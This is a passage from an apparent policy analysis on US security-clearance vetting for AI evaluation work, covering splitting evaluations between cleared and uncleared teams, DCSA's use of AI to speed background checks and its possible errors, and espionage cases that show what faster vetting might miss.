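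### Doing more of the work unclassified

Agencies could also reduce the number of jobs that need a clearance. An outside team already developed the DualChem chemistry benchmark with CAISI. On other projects, uncleared staff could build the tests and run the models, and a smaller cleared team could compare the results with intelligence.

CAISI could hire a biologist to do the unclassified part of an evaluation while sponsoring their clearance, much as Britain's AI Security Institute appears to let some staff start on a lower clearance. The biologist would contribute less at first, but CAISI could choose from every qualified American biologist instead of only those with a current TS/SCI clearance.

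The disadvantages are practical. Someone has to decide what is safe to release, write separate versions of reports and keep the two teams from misunderstanding each other. Facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when an adversary combines them. For example, a list of the software flaws in a test might show which government systems are weak. The uncleared team could also spend months on a threat that intelligence has already ruled out.

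Only this option could do much for non-citizens, who could contribute through a university, company or charity even where the government post requires citizenship.

### AI in background checks

DCSA is trying to speed up the investigations with AI. In June 2026 an official told DiMolfetta that the agency wanted AI "to make these little tiny decisions" and then pass the results to a human. The agency says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours.

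AI can speed up only part of the clearance process. It may finish a records search in an afternoon, but the file can still wait months for an adjudicator. DCSA does not appear to have published how much time AI tools save per case or how often they make mistakes.

Software can raise a false alarm, for instance by confusing an applicant with someone who has the same name, or miss a real problem, such as an undisclosed company in a foreign register. Such mix-ups may be more common for people with Chinese or Arabic names, which have several spellings in English.

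A human reviewer is more likely to catch a false alarm than a missed problem, because the software flags false alarms for review but the reviewer may never see what it missed. DCSA could measure how often the software misses problems by having investigators fully check a random sample of the files it found clean. Even a 1 percent error rate would affect 1,000 people in every 100,000 cases.

### What faster vetting could let through

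Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver before he applied to the CIA, and his case shows what a hurried check might miss. An official deciding on interim access would have had only Shriver's answers and some database checks. Shriver had a strong reason to lie on the form, and American databases might not have shown payments from officers he met in China. If another agency had given him interim access, he could have copied files for months before an investigator asked how he had supported himself in Shanghai.

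Even a full investigation could not have stopped Korbein Schultz, an Army analyst who sold sensitive military information, because his buyer contacted him only after he had his clearance.

Continuous vetting is meant to catch problems that arise after someone is cleared. It makes letting people start sooner easier to defend, because a mistake in the initial decision can be caught before the next reinvestigation years later.

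The government's automated checks work only on things recorded in databases officials can search. They are good at finding arrests, unpaid loans and suspicious bank transfers, but much less likely to find a cash payment, an encrypted message or a threat to someone's parents in China. For those, the government depends on cleared staff to report what happens to them and on colleagues to notice when something is wrong.

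People also have to investigate the alerts, and this work tripled in the spring of 2026. If DCSA clears people faster without hiring more investigators, it may have to choose between following up alerts and processing the next group of applicants.

Continuous vetting offsets the risk of letting applicants start quickly better in some cases than in others. If an applicant has a tax debt, officials can monitor her payment and credit records and stop her access if she falls behind. They have no comparable way to monitor another applicant's friendship with a lecturer in Beijing, so an interview before that applicant sees any secrets is harder to replace.
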